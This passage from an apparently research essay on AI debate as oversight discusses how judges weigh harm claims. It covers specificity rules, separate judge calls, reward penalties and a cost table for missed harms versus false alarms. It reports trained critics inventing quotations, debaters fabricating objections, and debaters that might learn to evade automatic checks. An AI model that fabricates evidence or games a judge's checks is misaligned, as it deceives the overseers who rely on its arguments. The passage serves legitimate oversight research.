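A true reply can also fail to persuade the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for classifying them itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or gave noisy feedback. In a debate about screening, B might likewise identify exactly why the accusation is unfair but fail to convince the judge.

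How often the rule would be needed depends on how often debaters make things up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that fabricated objections were rare on the ARC benchmark (0.8% to 1.7%) but more common on programming contests (3.0% to 10.7%). Those debaters had not been trained to win, so the rates could be much higher after training.

Requiring the accuser to be specific would turn many labels into claims that the opponent can dispute. In the screening debate, A would have to say which patients would die, roughly how many, and why, instead of just saying "That is a monstrous proposal." A should also have to say how many people the programme itself would harm, since otherwise A could describe the deaths in detail and leave out the injuries.

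Indirect evidence suggests that specific questions help judges. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots discuss mental health, replaces a general rating with up to 35 narrow questions, most of them about whether a reply is harmful in a particular way. The answer to each question determines the next. The change made clinicians' ratings more consistent with one another and model judges' ratings more consistent with the clinicians'. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise suggest asking safety judges whether a reply contains a particular kind of harmful content instead of which reply is safer.

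A specific accusation can still be false. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained invented quotations, and a debater could invent a death toll just as easily. The judge would need a source for the figure, and a vivid false detail might persuade it more than a vague label would. The word limits that stop critics from dominating a debate would also leave little room for details and sources.

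A separate ruling on harm would work differently for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether a lock opens without its key, the judge could strike out every claim about what burglars might do with the answer. On a moral question, such as whether to end a screening programme, the judge would decide which harm claims are supported and how large the harms are, then pass only those findings to the final ruling.

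The two rulings should probably come from separate calls to the model. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one criterion may depend on which others are in the prompt. A judge that has called a plan dangerous might therefore find the argument for it less convincing.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a similar procedure on judges that tended to pick a side when the evidence conflicted. The judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim without giving a verdict, then received its list in a new call and decided. This roughly halved the error, but for the strongest judge, most of the apparent improvement did not depend on whether the evidence really conflicted. Knowing both sides is evidently not enough to make a judge weigh them properly. The procedure would also leave the training of a judge that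 rules on harm unchanged, so the judge might accept weak harm claims when listing the evidence and make them look more authoritative when deciding.

Any rule a developer chooses will probably need to affect the debaters' reward. Kenton and colleagues deducted reward from debaters who exceeded the word limit, but not from those who ignored their request to be fair. A rule against bare labels could work if an automatic check found them and reduced the debater's reward, though debaters might then learn to insult each other in ways the check misses.

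### The cost of ignoring true harm claims

All of these remedies could make a judge too dismissive of harm claims. Suppose debaters make 100 harm claims and 30 of them are true and relevant. A judge that accepts them all makes 70 errors, and one that ignores them all makes 30. Ignoring them looks better if both kinds of error are equally bad, but missing a real harm may be much worse than taking a false alarm seriously.

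Let c be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as missing one sound claim. Accepting every claim produces 70 false alarms, and ignoring every claim misses 30 sound ones, which is as bad as 30 × c false alarms. Ignoring every claim is therefore worse when c is greater than 70 / 30, or about 2.33. If a missed harm means patients die and a false alarm means a health service studies a proposal for another month, c could easily be far higher.

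A judge that examines each claim can do better than either. If it wrongly rejects 6 of the 30 sound claims and wrongly accepts 14 of the other 70, its weighted error total is 14 + 6 × c.

| Cost of a missed harm (c) | Accept all claims | Ignore all claims | Examine each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 2.33 | 70 | 70 | 28 |
| 5 | 70 | 150 | 44 |
| 10 | 70 | 300 | 74 |

If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, even this fairly careful judge does slightly worse than one that accepts every claim. It avoids 56 false alarms but misses six sound claims, which are as bad as 60 false alarms. This calculation gives all missed harms the same weight and all false alarms the same weight, although some accepted claims would not change the verdict.

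The share of sound claims would also change during training. If the judge accepts every claim, debaters will learn to make more unsound ones. If unsound claims rose from 70 to 270 while sound ones stayed at 30, ignoring every claim would be worse than accepting every claim only if c were above 9. If the judge ignores every claim, debaters have no reason to mention harm even when it is real, and the judge loses warnings it may badly need.
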